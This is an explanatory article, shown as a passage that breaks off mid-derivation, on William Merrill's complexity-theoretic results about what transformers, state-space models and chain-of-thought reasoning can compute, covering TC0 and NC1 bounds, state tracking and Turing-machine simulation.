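# William Merrill's research on what transformers can compute

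## Merrill's research programme and the complexity theory behind it

William Merrill is a computer scientist who works on the theory of language models. He mainly studies the transformer, the neural network design used in almost every large language model. He asks which problems a transformer can solve in principle and which it cannot, however much data and training it gets. To answer this, he uses computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry needed to solve them.

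Merrill was a predoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) from 2019 to 2021 and then began a doctorate at New York University's Center for Data Science, according to his CV (Merrill, 2023). Tal Linzen advised him there, and Ashish Sabharwal of Ai2 co-wrote most of his theorems about transformers. Merrill finished the doctorate in 2025 and worked at Ai2 as a postdoctoral researcher. He is now an assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) and still works part-time for Ai2, according to his TTIC profile.

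The earliest papers in the programme listed on Merrill's homepage, from 2019 and 2020, compare older, recurrent networks with automata, which are simple abstract machines. In 2022 Merrill, Sabharwal and Noah Smith related an idealised transformer to a class of circuits, and two papers in 2023 did the same under more realistic assumptions. Work on chain of thought (the intermediate text a model writes and rereads before it answers) followed in 2024, and work on extra depth and blank padding tokens in 2025. Part of the motive is practical, since a proof that one design cannot do something is a reason to try another. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Wisconsin, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that such studies "remove some of the magic".

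### What a model can express and what training finds

Proving theorems about which problems a model can solve requires an exact definition of "problem". *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) surveys a field that defines problems as formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, and the task is to decide whether a given string belongs to the set. For example, the question "Is there a route from A to B in this graph?" becomes the set of all strings that describe a graph with such a route. A model solves the problem if it answers correctly for every string, of any length.

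An architecture's expressive power is the set of problems that some setting of its weights can solve, whether or not training finds that setting. Learnability concerns what training does find. The Oxford thesis *Expressivity and learnability of sequence models* treats the two in turn. Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues, who organised a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, also posed them as separate questions in *Theory of Neural Language Models*. At the seminar, Merrill gave a tutorial on ways to increase expressivity.

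If no setting of a transformer's weights solves a problem, training cannot produce one that does. Even if such a setting exists, training may miss it, or may find weights that work on short inputs and fail on long ones.

Impossibility results are therefore more useful for predicting failure, but they are much harder to prove because they must cover every setting of the weights. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow used neural networks to make this point in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He wrote that proving that no efficient algorithm can find large groups of mutual friends in a social network would require showing that every possible set of weights fails, and that every other efficient algorithm fails too.

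### What a transformer computes in a single pass

A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. In the attention step, position $i$ computes a score for every position $j$ up to and including itself, converts the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and takes the weighted average

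$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector that the layer derives from position $j$. In the second step a small feedforward network processes each position on its own. After the last layer the model reads its answer off the final position. One such run through all the layers is a single pass.

Each layer of a transformer processes all positions at the same time, which is why transformers train quickly on parallel hardware. The number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so a model with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of computation whether the input has ten tokens or a million. A longer input only makes each round wider, because there are more positions to attend to. Complexity theorists were studying wide, shallow computations like this long before transformers existed.

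### Circuits, depth and uniformity

They model such a computation as a circuit, which is a network of logic gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, with wires that never loop back. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between an input and the output. If all gates on a level fire together, depth is the running time on an ideal parallel machine and size is the amount of hardware. "Polynomial size" means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$.

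A single circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a problem with inputs of all lengths needs a circuit family, with one circuit $C_n$ for each input length $n$. The definition does not require an algorithm that constructs $C_n$ from $n$, so a circuit family can decide some problems that no algorithm can. One example is the set of strings whose length $n$ is the serial number of a computer program that eventually halts. An algorithm that decided membership in this set would also decide the halting problem, which is impossible. A circuit family can decide it because all strings of the same length have the same answer, so each $C_n$ only has to output a constant "yes" or "no".

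Uniformity closes the loophole by requiring one simple procedure that builds $C_n$ from $n$. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict version in which the wiring must be describable in first-order logic. Uniformity suits transformers because they apply the same finite set of weights at every input length.

### From TC0 to P

Complexity classes group problems by the resources that suffice to solve them. Five of them carry nearly all of Merrill's results.

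**TC0** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates may take majority votes over any number of inputs. One example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. A majority gate with some constant inputs added can test whether there are at least $k$ ones, and the circuit runs this test for every $k$ at once. The next levels check whether "at least $k$" holds and "at least $k+1$" fails for some odd $k$. The depth does not grow with the length of the string. TC0 also contains less obvious problems, such as multiplying $n$ numbers. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, sketch a method for products of constants that takes logarithms, adds them all in constant depth, and exponentiates the sum with a truncated Taylor series.

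**NC1** allows circuits of two-input gates with depth proportional to the logarithm of $n$. Such circuits can find the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps. This is an example of state tracking, which means following how something changes through a sequence of updates. Each swap is a rearrangement of five objects, and a small, fixed amount of circuitry can combine two neighbouring rearrangements into one. Combining neighbours in pairs halves the list, so about $\log_2 n$ rounds reduce it to a single rearrangement. Parity allows a shortcut because only the count of ones matters, but the cups' final position depends on the order of the swaps, and nobody knows how to compute it in constant depth.

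**L** is the class of problems that a machine can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$, which is only enough to store a few positions in the input. One such problem is whether the path from node A ever reaches node B in a graph where exactly one arrow leaves each node. The machine needs to store only its current node and the number of steps so far.

**NL** adds guessing. Each node may now have several outgoing arrows, and the machine guesses which to follow. The answer is "yes" if some sequence of guesses reaches B. Nobody knows how to solve this problem in logarithmic memory without guessing.

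**P** contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. A typical hard example is circuit evaluation, which means computing a circuit's output from its description and input bits. Going through the gates in order and writing down each result is fast, but it takes far more than logarithmic memory. The problem is much easier if no gate's result is used twice, because the circuit is then a Boolean formula, and evaluating formulas is in NC1.

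Each class contains the one before it:

$$\mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{NL} \subseteq \mathsf{P}.$$

Each of the examples for NC1, L, NL and P is also complete for its class, meaning that any other problem in the class can be translated into it by a very simple procedure. This makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

The difference in depth between the classes matters for hardware. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, Merrill and colleagues calculate, logarithmic depth is proportional to 16 to 20, whereas the square of the logarithm is proportional to 256 to 400. They also use the classes to rank architectures, with transformers at the bottom, within TC0. Recurrent networks with a nonlinear update, which read one token at a time and revise a running memory, can solve problems complete for L, or even for P if their internal numbers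 may have polynomially many bits. But engineers probably cannot run them in parallel nearly as well. In the paper's experiments, only nonlinear recurrent networks performed well on a graph connectivity task complete for L.

### Results that rest on an unproved separation

Nobody has proved that any step in this chain is strict, or even that TC0 and P are different classes. Most complexity theorists believe they are, and most of Merrill's limits assume it.

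Everything a transformer computes in a single pass lies in TC0, and tracking the five cups is complete for NC1. If a transformer could track them in a single pass for lists of every length, the problem would be in TC0, and so would every other problem in NC1. So if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer can do it. This result is conditional because the implication has been proved but the premise that TC0 differs from NC1 has not. Limits on graph connectivity have the same form, with L or NL in place of NC1, and some limits on stronger models assume that L differs from P.

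Published summaries sometimes omit the premise. In the abstract of *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) describe graph connectivity and the simulation of finite-state machines as "provably unsolvable" for transformers that answer immediately, which is true only if the separations hold. If TC0 equalled NC1, the argument about the cups would fail, but transformers might still be unable to track the cups, since TC0 is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute.

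### The separations in late 2026

Experts' belief in the premise is decent evidence but not proof, as 2026 showed. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, on which researchers had based many other hardness results. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a formula made of three-variable clauses, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm takes time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ when the number of clauses is polynomial in $n$, an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. He added that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. The refutation did not show any of the classes above to be equal, and Merrill's premises do not depend on the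 hypothesis.

OpenAI's large release of 6 October included a proof about L, one of the five classes. It shows that randomness adds no computational power to a machine with logarithmic memory, and Fortnow listed it among the main results in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The proof does not change what is known about how L relates to its neighbouring classes. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's web page of the release's results in theoretical computer science and nearby fields, lists no separation of TC0 from NC1 or of L from P.

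The result that comes closest is the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both released in November. It concerns algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers where ordinary gates combine bits. The hard function is the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix,

$$\mathrm{PERM}(A) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_{i,\sigma(i)},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all ways of reordering the columns. If the entries are zeros and ones that record which worker can do which job, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. The determinant has the same formula with some signs flipped, and it is easy to compute. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs algebraic circuits of size $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, which eventually exceeds every polynomial.

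The proof that VP ≠ VNP gives little reason to expect a proof of TC0 ≠ NC1 next. Fortnow argued in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, so a function can be hard for the first and easy for the second, and that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Such forecasts can be wrong, however. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch admitted in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove the latest matrix multiplication method optimal, and then OpenAI did so within weeks, though that result is also about arithmetic circuits.

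The known lower bounds for TC0 are very weak. Theorists proved in the 1980s that constant-depth circuits made only of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity at polynomial size, but their methods fail for TC0 circuits, which also have majority gates. According to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, the best lower bound for computing parity with a threshold circuit of depth $d$ is about $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires, with $c \approx 2.41$. At depth 5 that is roughly $n^{1.012}$, barely more than one wire per input bit. Separating TC0 from a larger class would require ruling out circuits of every polynomial size.

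The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same shape, proved for a problem complete for NC1 and for every $c > 1$, would imply TC0 ≠ NC1. The catalogue still listed the question as open in August 2026. One known obstacle is the natural proofs barrier. Many lower-bound proofs work by finding an easily checked property that most functions have but functions with small circuits lack. As Krishnan and Mossel explain, such a property for TC0 would break certain cryptographic functions that TC0 circuits can compute, so if those functions are secure, a proof of this kind cannot separate TC0 from larger classes.

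### One limit without a premise

A few limits do not depend on unproved assumptions. In 1999 Eric Allender proved that the permanent is not in uniform TC0. The proof relies on uniformity. Because a short procedure describes each uniform family, one can list all the families and define a function that differs from each of them on some input. Allender showed that if uniform TC0 contained the permanent, it would also contain such a function, which is a contradiction. A transformer's single pass stays within uniform TC0, so no transformer can compute permanents of every size in one pass, whatever its weights.

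This is a proven limit on transformers, but it rules out little that anyone wanted them to do. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and no efficient algorithm for it is known on any kind of computer. A laptop can solve the cup and graph-path tasks in an instant, but the proof that a transformer can't solve them in a single pass still depends on an unproven premise.

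## Why a transformer that answers at once is limited

Whatever a transformer computes in a single pass lies in TC0. This half of the argument about the cups doesn't depend on a conjecture, and Merrill and his co-authors proved it over three papers. They began with a simplified kind of attention, then allowed any kind, and finally narrowed the class.

### Saturated attention

Earlier theorists had simplified attention to hard attention, in which each position puts all its weight on the one position with the highest score. Transformers with hard attention can only solve problems in AC0, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Such circuits cannot even decide whether most bits in a string are ones.

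*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) studies a looser rule, saturated attention, which spreads the weight evenly over all positions that tie for the highest score. If every position ties, the head outputs the average of the whole input, and the average of a string of bits exceeds one half exactly when most of them are ones. The team also trained real one-layer transformers on this task, using strings averaging about 50 bits. The models learned it and could still do it on longer strings, where they did best with no information about position.

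What a saturated transformer can compute depends on which numbers it can use. Suppose it can use any fraction, and a 1 at position $i$ gets the value $1/p_i$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th prime, while every 0 gets the value zero. A head that adds these values turns the string 101 into $1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10$. Because $10 = 2 \times 5$, and 2 and 5 are the first and third primes, the 1s must be at positions 1 and 3. A single vector therefore holds the entire input. If the model can then apply any function to that vector, it can recognise every formal language, even undecidable ones.

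Merrill and colleagues considered this construction unrealistic and switched to floating-point numbers, whose denominators are powers of two. They also required that no internal function lengthen its input by more than a constant factor. Every vector then has at most a constant times $\log n$ bits, too few to hold a long input, and the model falls within TC0.

This was the non-uniform version of TC0, which doesn't require a single procedure for building the circuits. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) later gave a uniform construction under slightly different assumptions. The bigger gap was that the 2021 proof didn't cover softmax, the function real transformers use to turn scores into weights. Softmax uses the exponential function, which can produce numbers with too many digits for that proof to handle.

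### The circuit for one layer

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal removed the restriction on attention. They assumed log precision, meaning that for an input of length $n$, every value in the model has at most $c \log n$ bits for some constant $c$, and the model's internal functions need no more memory than that. Attention can use any scoring rule that meets this condition, including softmax. They proved that such transformers are in logspace-uniform TC0, where "logspace-uniform" means that a machine with logarithmic memory can write out the circuit for each input length.

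The proof relies on lookup tables. A function of $c \log n$ bits has only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs, which is polynomial in $n$, so a circuit can list them all, with one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each bit of output. Including the NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3 for any function. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 2$, the input has about 20 bits and the table has about a million rows.

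The circuit for one layer then goes as follows.

1. For every pair of positions $i$ and $j$, a table converts their two vectors into an attention score. This adds depth 3.
2. For every $i$, an addition circuit sums the $n$ scores. Call its depth $d_\oplus$.
3. Another table divides each score by that sum and multiplies the vector at $j$ by the result, for depth 3 again.
4. A second addition circuit sums the $n$ weighted vectors, for depth $d_\oplus$.
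5. A final table carries out the feedforward step, along with the normalisation and the shortcut connections around it, for another 3.

The circuit needs threshold gates for the additions, the only steps that take in all $n$ positions at once. A threshold gate tests whether at least $k$ of its inputs are ones. With such gates, a circuit of fixed depth can add arbitrarily many short numbers. The sums are approximate, as on a real computer, which drops terms too small to affect the stored result.

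The circuit handles all positions and all heads side by side, so the depths add up only from layer to layer. With depth 3 for the initial embedding of the tokens, a transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

For 80 layers, the formula gives $723 + 160\,d_\oplus$. The transformer is limited because the formula does not depend on the input length $n$. A machine with logarithmic memory can print the circuit because it only needs counters for the layer, the position and the row of the table.

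The proof covers a model that answers after one pass, but not one that can read its own earlier output, as in chain of thought.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if TC0 differs from P, a log-precision transformer cannot solve every system of linear equations or always decide whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string. They also proved that a transformer can evaluate any TC0 circuit if the prompt contains a description of that circuit.

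### What changes with more or fewer bits

Identifying a position in an input of $n$ tokens takes about $\log n$ bits, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. If each number had $n$ bits, the lookup tables would have $2^n$ rows and the proof would fail.

However, extra precision alone does not get a transformer out of TC0. David Chiang proved in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) that softmax transformers stay in TC0 even if their numbers have polynomially many bits, and that saturated transformers stay there even without rounding. This is compatible with the prime-number construction because that construction needs an arbitrary function after the attention step, where a real transformer has an ordinary feedforward network.

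Fixed precision matters much more. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer whose numbers have a constant number of bits drops to AC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) similarly shows that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens compute exactly AC0 with constant precision and exactly TC0 with growing precision, even if the vectors become polynomially wide.

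A fixed-precision attention head cannot average over arbitrarily many positions, because it must give each of $n$ positions the weight $1/n$, which rounds to zero when $n$ is large enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* that a head with $p$ bits of precision can give nonzero weight to at most $2^{2^p}$ positions.

An AC0 bound gives limits that don't depend on a conjecture, since AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity. With two cups and a list of "swap" and "leave" instructions, the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, so a fixed-precision transformer provably cannot track even two cups for lists of every length. But the bound also rules out computing majority, which small transformers learn without trouble.

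With 16-bit formats, the bound takes effect only at lengths that hardly matter in practice. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formulas, the common float16 format allows uniform attention over $2^{26}$ tokens, about 67 million, and bfloat16 allows $2^{134}$. An 8-bit format allows only 2,048, and they expected language models that use it to generalise poorly to longer inputs. They therefore regard log precision as the better model of practice. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) instead treats fixed-precision arithmetic as the most faithful picture of real implementations. Hardware does use fixed precision, but log precision better predicts what transformers do at the lengths people use.

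### The bound as a logical sentence

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* also restates the bound in a form that is easier to read than a circuit. First-order logic can describe strings with statements such as "some position holds an a and the next position holds a b". Merrill and Sabharwal use FO(M), which adds a majority quantifier: $\mathsf{M}i.\,\phi(i)$ means that $\phi$ is true of at least half the positions $i$. The logic can also compare positions and read the binary digits of a position's number. For example, this sentence describes the strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

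$$\mathsf{M}i.\,\mathsf{a}(i) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{M}j.\,\mathsf{b}(j) \;\wedge\; \neg\exists k,\ell.\,\big(\mathsf{a}(k) \wedge \mathsf{b}(\ell) \wedge \ell < k\big).$$

At least half the letters are a's, at least half are b's, and no b comes before an a.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every log-precision transformer with fixed weights and yes-or-no answers, some FO(M) sentence gives the same answer on every input of every length. They built circuits for the embedding, attention, feedforward and output components and joined them in blocks of equal size. This layout is regular enough that a procedure running in time proportional to $\log n$ can work out any gate's type and which gates feed it. Such transformers are therefore in log-time-uniform TC0, which theorists had known since 1990 to be the same class as FO(M).

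The stricter uniformity matters because Allender proved that log-time-uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent. This paper therefore established, without unproven assumptions, that transformers cannot compute it either. Also, because integer division is complete for FO(M), for any transformer and any input, first-order logic can define two integers from the input such that the transformer's answer is a particular bit of their quotient.

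Transformers can be translated into FO(M) sentences, but Merrill and Sabharwal believe that transformers cannot express many FO(M) sentences. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the TC0 bound "essentially tight", but they rely on a result for transformers whose vectors grow polynomially with the length of the input, and real models have vectors of fixed width.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and the instructions are to swap positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 2. Following them in turn gives

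$$\text{ABCDE} \to \text{CBADE} \to \text{CBEDA} \to \text{CDEBA} \to \text{DCEBA}.$$

Applying the four swaps one at a time takes four steps, but workers in parallel can do it in two rounds. In the first round, one worker combines the first two swaps into a single rearrangement, which turns ABCDE into CBEDA. Another combines the last two into a rearrangement that turns ABCDE into DACBE. In the second round, a worker applies the second rearrangement to the result of the first and gets DCEBA. Applying them in the wrong order gives CAEBD, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough. This method takes 20 rounds for a million swaps, and the number of rounds keeps growing with the number of swaps, while a constant-depth circuit has only a fixed number of rounds.

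A theorem that David Barrington published in 1989 gives reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the rounds. He proved that the problem of rearranging five objects is complete for NC1 by showing how to convert any NC1 circuit into a list of rearrangements.

Choose a rearrangement $\sigma$ that moves all five cups around a single cycle. Each gate gets a list whose overall effect is $\sigma$ if the gate outputs 1 and nothing if it outputs 0. For an input bit the list has one entry, and for NOT it is enough to add one entry that undoes $\sigma$. For an AND gate, take a list for one input with effect $\sigma$ and a list for the other with effect $\tau$, and perform

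$$\sigma,\ \tau,\ \sigma^{-1},\ \tau^{-1}$$

in that order, where $\sigma^{-1}$ undoes $\sigma$. If either input is 0, its lists do nothing and the other two cancel, so no cup moves. If both are 1, the cups do move. For example, let $\sigma$ send position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and let $\tau$ send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The combined effect sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, which is again a cycle through all five.

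Relabelling the cups turns any such cycle into any other, so the construction can continue up the circuit. Each level makes the list at most about four times as long, so its length is still polynomial after logarithmically many levels. The final order of the cups therefore gives the circuit's output. With four cups or fewer, the construction fails after a few levels because the combined moves leave every cup where it started, and TC0 circuits can solve the tracking problem.

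If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer can find the final order in a single pass for lists of swaps of every length. This limit does not apply to a model that writes down the order after each swap, because it no longer answers in one pass.

The same structure appears in less artificial tasks. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) encodes the cups as chess pieces and each swap as twelve moves, and proves that tracking a chessboard is NC1-complete if each move lists only the starting and target squares. Ordinary chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. Programs that swap the entries of a list and stories in which people trade coins have the same structure.

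### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits.

1. Training at very large scale requires an architecture that processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, in a number of rounds that does not grow with the text.
2. Whatever such an architecture computes, with numbers of realistic length, is in TC0.
3. Some sequential problems, such as tracking the five cups, are outside TC0.

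It follows that no architecture suited to training at scale can solve those problems in a single pass. Premise 3 is the familiar conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. Premise 2 is close to the definition of TC0, but it must be checked for each architecture. Premise 1 is the weakest because it is a claim about engineering, and a number of rounds that grows very slowly might work just as well. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggested that the limits could be "not a curse but a blessing" if they make learning easier, but said they had no evidence for this.

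### State-space models as a test

State-space models are a good test because their designers wanted both sides of the tradeoff. These models train in parallel, yet they keep a running memory, as a recurrent network does. A layer updates its memory $h_i$ when it reads token $x_i$ by

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices. Since no nonlinear function intervenes between updates, one can expand the recurrence into a sum:

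$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\Big) B_j x_j.$$

Whether TC0 circuits can simulate a state-space model depends on how hard the products of the $A_k$ are to compute. In S4, an early state-space model, the matrix is the same at every step, so each product is a power of one matrix, which TC0 circuits can compute. In Mamba, a later and better-known model, the matrix depends on the token but is diagonal, so each product reduces to multiplying ordinary numbers, which is also in TC0. Merrill and colleagues concluded that log-precision versions of both models lie in logspace-uniform TC0. If TC0 differs from NC1, neither can track the five cups. The paper's title calls their running memory, or state, an "illusion" because it seems to set them apart from transformers but does not help with this task.

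The team used three tasks to test whether trained models behave this way. In each, the model reads a sequence of elements from a set of 60 and must give the running product after each element. The tasks differ only in how the elements combine.

- $A_5$ contains the rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Its problem is NC1-complete.
- In $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ the order of the elements matters, but the problem is in TC0.
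- $\mathbb{Z}_{60}$ is addition modulo 60, where the order does not matter.

The researchers plotted the smallest number of layers, from one to four, that reached 90% accuracy on sequences of up to about 20 elements. A one-layer recurrent network succeeded on all three tasks at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew on both $A_5$ and $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$. The transformer always needed at least as many layers as the two state-space models, and often more.

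The theorem predicts the $A_5$ result but not the $A_4 \times \mathbb{Z}_5$ result, because a TC0 circuit can solve the second problem. Either these architectures cannot express everything in TC0 or training fails to find the solution, and the experiment cannot show which. According to *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, transformers and state-space models cover distinct fragments of TC0, so sharing an upper bound does not make them equivalent.

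Merrill and colleagues also provided the best evidence against premise 1. They altered S4 so that $A_i$ could be any matrix computed from the current token. Each swap of the cups can then be represented by a matrix of zeros and ones, and the product of these matrices gives the final order, so one layer is enough. In the experiments, one layer of this model, called IDS4, learned all three tasks as well as the recurrent network did. IDS4 still runs in parallel, because hardware can multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, as the two workers combined swaps, and finish in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. The recurrent network can't be parallelised this way because it applies a nonlinear function at every step.

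So tracking the cups does take more rounds, but only a logarithmic number instead of a constant one. Merrill and colleagues left open whether such models are practical for large-scale language modelling. One worry is that long products of matrices can make the training signal vanish or explode, although Mamba already faces a version of that problem.

### Inputs of bounded length

All these theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, whereas every real model has a maximum input length. Up to any fixed length there are only finitely many inputs, so a big enough table could hold all the answers, and the difference between TC0 and NC1 disappears. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their results do not rule out transformers solving hard problems when the input length $n$ is small. The theorem also does not specify a length at which failure must begin.

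The objection is strong in the case of the cups. Combining a million swaps in pairs takes 20 rounds, and a large model has more than 20 layers. The theorem shows only that, if TC0 differs from NC1, no single set of weights works at every length.

Merrill and Sabharwal used this kind of objection themselves when they set aside the AC0 bound on fixed-precision transformers because it takes effect only at enormous lengths. A critic could fairly ask why the TC0 bound should be treated differently, and only experiments can answer that. Transformers learn majority, which the AC0 bound rules out, and generalise to longer strings. But on the $A_5$ task, which the TC0 bound rules out, small transformers already needed extra layers for sequences of 20 elements or fewer. This is good evidence that the TC0 bound describes a difficulty real models have, though it comes from models with very few layers.

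## What chain of thought adds, by the number of steps

A transformer that writes intermediate tokens runs one pass for each of them, and every pass reads all the tokens written so far. The number of layers stays fixed, but the number of passes can grow with the input, so the single-pass bound no longer applies. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the gain depends on the number of tokens the model may write.

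### Tracking the cups by writing down their order

A model that may write before it answers can track the five cups by writing down their order after each swap, so no pass has to carry out more than one swap. For the four swaps in the earlier example, it writes CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA and DCEBA. Five cups can be in only 120 orders, so each order can be a single token. To write the next order, the model needs the current order, which it has just written, and the next swap, which it must find in the input. With ten possible swaps, a table of 1,200 entries gives the new order in every case, and a feedforward network of fixed size can store that table.

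The same method simulates any finite-state automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The languages these machines recognise are called regular. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every regular language there is a transformer that recognises it with $n+1$ steps on inputs of length $n$. Without intermediate steps, transformers cannot recognise all regular languages unless TC0 equals NC1.

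### The general bounds

Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ intermediate tokens on inputs of length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal compare it with what a Turing machine can do. A Turing machine has a finite set of states and one or more tapes divided into cells. At each step it reads the cell under its head on each tape, may write a new symbol there, and moves the head by one cell. They proved that

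$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

$$\text{and}\quad \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

$\mathsf{TIME}$ contains the problems a Turing machine can solve within the given number of steps, and $\mathsf{SPACE}$ contains those it can solve within the given number of tape cells, both up to a constant factor. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. The table lists the consequences.

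| Steps written | Enough for | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to $\log n$ | No concrete problem that the paper could identify beyond a single pass | L |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every regular language, and anything a Turing machine does in linear time | Context-sensitive languages, and roughly quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Every problem in P | P |

The context-sensitive languages, a class from the theory of grammars, include everything a machine can decide with memory proportional to the length of the input. The result in the last row was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

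The upper bounds have short proofs. For the space bound, a machine can store only the tokens written so far and recompute each pass from scratch. Each pass is in TC0, so it needs only logarithmic memory, which the machine can reuse for the next pass. The time bound follows because there are $n + t(n)$ passes, each pass compares one position with at most $n + t(n)$ others, and each comparison involves numbers of logarithmic length.

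A polynomial number of steps can be large. Depth-first search finds a route through a directed graph in about $n^2$ steps on a Turing machine, so this construction would need on the order of a million tokens for a graph described in a thousand tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for polynomially many passes is probably intractable in practice.

### Simulating a Turing machine, one token per step

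The inclusion $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ requires a transformer that simulates a Turing machine and writes one token for each machine step. The tape can grow as long as the computation, so a vector with logarithmically many bits cannot hold it. Instead of storing the tape, Merrill and Sabharwal have each token record one move: the state the machine entered, the symbols it wrote and the direction in which each head moved. The transformer then recovers the cell it needs from these tokens.

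1. It combines all the moves so far to get the head's current position.
2. It finds the most recent earlier token at which the head stood at that position.
3. It reads off the symbol written there. If no earlier token matches, the cell is still blank.
4. A feedforward network applies the machine's rule for this state and symbol, which gives the next token.

Suppose the machine writes X in cell 0 and moves right, writes Y in cell 1 and moves right, then writes Z in cell 2 and moves left. The moves add up to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the head is at cell 1, where the machine last wrote Y. To read the tape that holds the original input, the model looks up the matching input token instead.

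### The layer-norm hash

Attention computes averages, not sums, which complicates the first step. At token $i$, the model gets the head position $h$ only as the fraction $h/i$. Cell 3 would appear as $3/7$ at token 7 and $3/10$ at token 10, so the model cannot compare the fractions directly.

The solution uses layer normalisation, a standard operation in transformers that shifts a vector to have mean zero and then scales it to length one. Merrill and Sabharwal apply it to four numbers:

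$$\phi\!\left(\tfrac{h}{i}, \tfrac{1}{i}\right) = \text{layer\_norm}\!\left(\tfrac{h}{i}, \tfrac{1}{i}, -\tfrac{h}{i}, -\tfrac{1}{i}\right) = \frac{(h,\ 1,\ -h,\ -1)}{\sqrt{2h^2+2}}.$$

The mean is already zero, and the scaling cancels $i$. The result, which they call the layer-norm hash, depends only on the cell number. Write $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ for the hashes of cells $q$ and $k$. The attention score that compares them is

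$$\phi_q \cdot \phi_k = \frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}.$$

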